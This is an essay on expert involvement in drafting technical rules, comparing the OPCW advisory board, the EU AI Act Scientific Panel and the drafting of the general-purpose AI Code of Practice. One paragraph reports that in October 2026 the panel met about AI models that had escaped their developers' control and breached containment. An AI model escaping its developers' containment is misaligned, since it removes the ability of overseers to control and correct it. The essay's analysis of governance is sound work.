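The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the Director-General of the OPCW to set up a board of independent scientists. The Director-General appoints its 25 members from candidates nominated by member states, and they serve in a personal capacity. Their reports go to the Director-General, who forwards them with comments to the member states, which need not act on them.

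*Education, Outreach & Codes of Conduct* (Pearson, 2005) traces one recommendation through this process. In 2002 the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which represents national chemical societies, reviewed scientific developments that affected the treaty and recommended, among other things, more effort to teach chemists about the ban. The board endorsed this in its report for the treaty's first review conference, which the Director-General sent to governments on 23 April 2003, five days before the conference opened. The conference encouraged states to raise awareness among scientists. Early in 2004 the OPCW and IUPAC agreed to hold a joint meeting, which brought 27 people from 18 countries to Oxford in July 2005. In 2015 the member states set up a separate advisory board for the subject.

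The board advises on the science, but states decide how much inspection to accept. They did not adopt its advice to count fermentation as synthesis, although the scientific case for it was at least as strong as the case for teaching chemists about the ban. Workshops for chemists cost little and oblige nobody, whereas the new reading of "synthesis" would have required some governments to declare breweries and fuel-alcohol plants and admit inspectors.

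### Sixty scientists for the AI Act

The AI Act's Scientific Panel has stricter entry rules than any of the older bodies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits it to 60 experts on two-year terms, whom the European Commission chooses after a public call. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or its close partners in the European Economic Area, with no more than three from any one country. No member may work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes members' names, CVs and declarations of interest.

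The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It has two formal tools:

- Alerts: a majority of the members can formally warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then question the provider, evaluate the model or designate it, even if its training compute was below 10^25.
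- Information: one member, with the support of a third of the panel, can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. The AI Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, or sees a risk to confidential data.

Before the panel had any members, *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) called it one of Europe's most influential digital governance bodies. Its formal influence is modest, though, because the Commission makes the final decision under both tools.

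The panel also started late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), applications closed in September 2025, and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The panel therefore had no part in setting the 10^25 threshold or in writing the guidelines or the Code of Practice, though it may advise on how to classify models. The European Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, and says most members work in universities.

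The AI Act's scientific panel spent most of its first months on incidents. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control. Its questions for OpenAI and Anthropic covered every case in which a model had breached containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members met in person for the first time on 23 November and planned work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. These topics did not include the compute thresholds, but the panel's work on evaluations could eventually produce the capability tests that the Act's drafters lacked.

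### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is the closest that the AI Act has come to open drafting. It sets out how providers can meet their duties but does not define a general-purpose model. It makes "systemic risk" more concrete by naming four risks that providers of the most capable models must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act.

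Thirteen independent experts wrote it as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and law professors such as Alexander Peukert, a copyright specialist. The process went as follows:

1. The AI Office held a consultation in the summer of 2024 and received almost 430 submissions.
2. It invited everyone eligible to an online meeting on 30 September, which nearly 1,000 people attended, as the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports.
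3. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and collected comments on each.
4. After further talks with providers, they finished the text on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the legal deadline.
5. On 1 August the Commission judged the Code adequate.

MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* criticises the process from the participants' point of view. Each working group had about 300 members. They could answer polls, fill in questionnaires and submit questions online, and ten people the organisers had selected in advance could speak at each meeting. None of them wrote the text. The pace suited organisations that could assign staff full time. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) adds that some participants praised the inclusive process but found the speed and the technical knowledge required to be barriers.

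Industry complained about the content. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, criticised the rules as overly prescriptive and possibly dangerous. It also objected to working groups "led by members of civil society", although most of the chairs were academics. Campaign groups complained that companies had better access. Both complaints can be true, since a company can dislike a text that it influenced more than anyone else did.

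OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### Seven arrangements side by side

In addition to the standing bodies and the Code, the table includes two temporary arrangements: the trial inspections for the chemical weapons treaty and public comment in the United States.

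| Arrangement | Which experts | Before or after the text is final | Wording tried on real cases? | How quickly the wording can change | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US technical advisory committees | Company engineers and officials | Before for the 2023 chip formula, after for the 2006 guide | Informally, since members classify their own products | Months, if the United States acts alone | Commerce Department or White House |
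| Wassenaar Experts Group | Government specialists, with a few company advisers | Before | No published trials | Once a year, if nobody objects | All 42 states |
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | Independent scientists | After | Rarely | Under a year for a schedule, almost never for an article | Member states |
| AI Act Scientific Panel | Independent scientists | After | Members can evaluate models for the Commission | As fast as the Commission reissues its guidelines | Commission |
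| Code of Practice | Independent authors, with companies and campaigners commenting | Before for the Code, after for the Act | No, but providers commented on their own practice | The first version took nine months | Commission, though companies may refuse to sign |
| CWC trial inspections | Chemists, officials and plant staff | Before | Yes, in 18 countries | Treaty negotiators could change it at each session | Negotiating states |
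| US public comment | Anyone, but mostly companies | Usually before | Yes, by commenters on their own products | Months to years | Commerce Department |

The trial inspections look best on timing and testing, because people who had to work with the draft tried it out while negotiators could still change it. They were also easy to arrange, since a government can ask a willing factory to admit mock inspectors. There is no equivalent for a rule on spyware, because the people most worth testing it on would not volunteer. But the 2013 text could easily have been tried on harmless cases, and a dozen bug reports and a few patching tools would have exposed much of what was wrong with it.

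### Were there no engineers in the room?

Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that legal definitions of AI fail because people without technical training write them. They examine eleven definitions and descriptions of "agentic AI", systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and find the same mistakes in documents from four continents. Two EU bodies reserve the term for systems in which several agents cooperate, though a single model with access to a database can do as much damage. Guidance from New South Wales describes agents as continuously learning, but most deployed models have fixed parameters, and the surrounding software merely feeds stored text back to them.

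Mistakes like these could have legal effects. A rule that required a new approval whenever an agent "learned" would require one for a change that had not happened. It could also fail to require one when a company gave the agent permission to alter customer records. An engineer would notice the problem on a first reading. When unconnected institutions make the same avoidable mistake, the cause may be the way they all write such texts. Osmond and Jego blame committees and consultations that include lawyers, diplomats and policy analysts but no engineers at the drafting stage.

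That is a serious argument, but they cite no drafting records, and what is known about the drafting does not fit it. One of the eleven texts comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement laboratory staffed by scientists and engineers. Another is the OECD's definition of an AI system, which Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, helped to revise in 2023. A third is a private bank's press release. Their own replacement definition, assembled from the documentation of six AI developers, describes agents as "autonomously perceiving context, planning", although they criticise the New South Wales text for the claim that agents perceive and plan. If engineers also write this way, involving them in the drafting will not remove words like "perceive" and "plan".

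The older cases support the same conclusion. Government specialists discussed the entry on intrusion software, and expert working groups wrote the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which hardly anybody could use. The Commission's own scientists analysed drafts of the AI Act. So the simple form of the claim is false. Three other explanations fit better, each for different cases.

One problem was that the experts had the wrong expertise. The delegates who wrote the rules for Schedule 1 had excellent chemists, but for the 30-day notice for saxitoxin they needed someone who tested mussels during red tides. The members who wrote the 2013 spyware entry knew which products they wanted to control, but they seem to have lacked people who regularly report software flaws to foreign companies.

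The late involvement of experts explains more of the AI Act. By the time the Commission's scientists recommended a definition based on measured capabilities, lawmakers had only a few months left and no agreed tests. This delay is hard to fix by inviting experts sooner, because nobody could have advised the Commission in 2019 about a model that did not yet exist.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is vague about law enforcement and nearly silent on herbicides because governments disagreed about what to permit. Chemists could easily have written clearer wording, but some governments would probably not have signed a treaty that used it.

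Technical experts and lawyers wrote the Code of Practice together from the start, but it still needed interpreting. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of a commitment that tells providers to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk among their staff. The study interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, as a court would, and turns the result into a checklist. The unclear part concerned management, on which machine learning researchers have no special authority.

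### How much a few cases can prove

A few counterexamples are enough to show that involving technical people does not guarantee a good definition, but these cases cannot show how much it helps on average. The cases are also not a random sample, because definitions become famous when they go wrong and historians find few complaints about the ones that work.

The 2013 spyware entry and its repair in 2017 are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same entry was negotiated in the same forum, under the same consensus rule and by almost the same members. Between those dates, the American delegation gained advisers from the security industry, but the government also came under heavy public pressure, which got those advisers invited. The advisers plausibly improved the text, but the comparison cannot separate their contribution from the effect of that pressure.

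Individual fixes to a text are easier to trace than general patterns. Mathews connects the trial inspections with the treaty's later rules on other chemical production facilities, and the limit in the saxitoxin amendment matches what the scientists had asked for. Both cases have a dated problem, a person who reported it and a clause that addresses it. They support the modest claim that trying a text on real users finds faults that drafters miss. It is unclear whether such trials would have rescued a text that governments disagreed about.

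### Experts from the regulated industry

The people who know a technology best often work for the companies that the law will bind. Company influence doesn't by itself prove capture, which is when a regulated industry shapes a rule to suit itself rather than the public. Western chemical firms had an interest in defeating the treaty's proposed fourth list and helped to do so, but Britain and Italy gave independent technical reasons for doubting the list.

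The Microsoft paper shows that a company can provide good evidence while serving its own interests. A government could check most of its examples of affected products, but its replacement wording would have exempted some of the spyware that the controls were meant to cover. Officials should seek a company's list of affected products, but be much more careful with any wording it proposes.

The drafting of the Code drew the most detailed accusations. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the process (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*) objected that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. The European Writers' Council, which took part in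 the process, made a similar complaint (2025, *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures*). A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, alleged that consultancies supporting the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

It is well established that access was unequal, because the organisers announced workshops for providers. MediaLaws says that civil society groups were not invited to any workshop, but that may be too strong, since the European Commission said in March 2025 that the chairs planned to invite them as well. There is less evidence that access changed the text, because outsiders can compare the drafts but could not hear what companies asked for in the closed workshops. Earlier drafts made it compulsory to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy, but the third draft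 made this optional, and several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested. Companies had pushed for a narrower list of risks, but the chairs may also have made the change because they believed that those risks were not specific to the most capable models.

The AI Act now puts companies and experts in separate bodies. Companies sit on an Advisory Forum, and the Commission picked its 174 ordinary members from more than 700 applicants, according to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026). Uuk reports that the Forum elected one co-chair for commercial views and another for non-commercial ones in November 2026. The Scientific Panel's ban on employment by a provider covers only current jobs, so Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI, can be members. This is a reasonable way to get inside knowledge without appointing current employees. Four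 of the thirteen people who wrote the Code also sit on the panel. They bring experience but may have to advise on how well their own text works.

The panel's independence makes it harder for its members to get information. An American committee can ask a chip designer across the table what a rule would do to next year's product, but the panel has no company staff and must go through the AI Office to learn anything that a provider has not published. Uuk describes an open letter criticizing the Act because its most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Excluding company staff reduces the risk that they will steer the panel's advice, but unless the AI Office checks what providers tell it, the panel will still rely largely on the companies' own account of their models.
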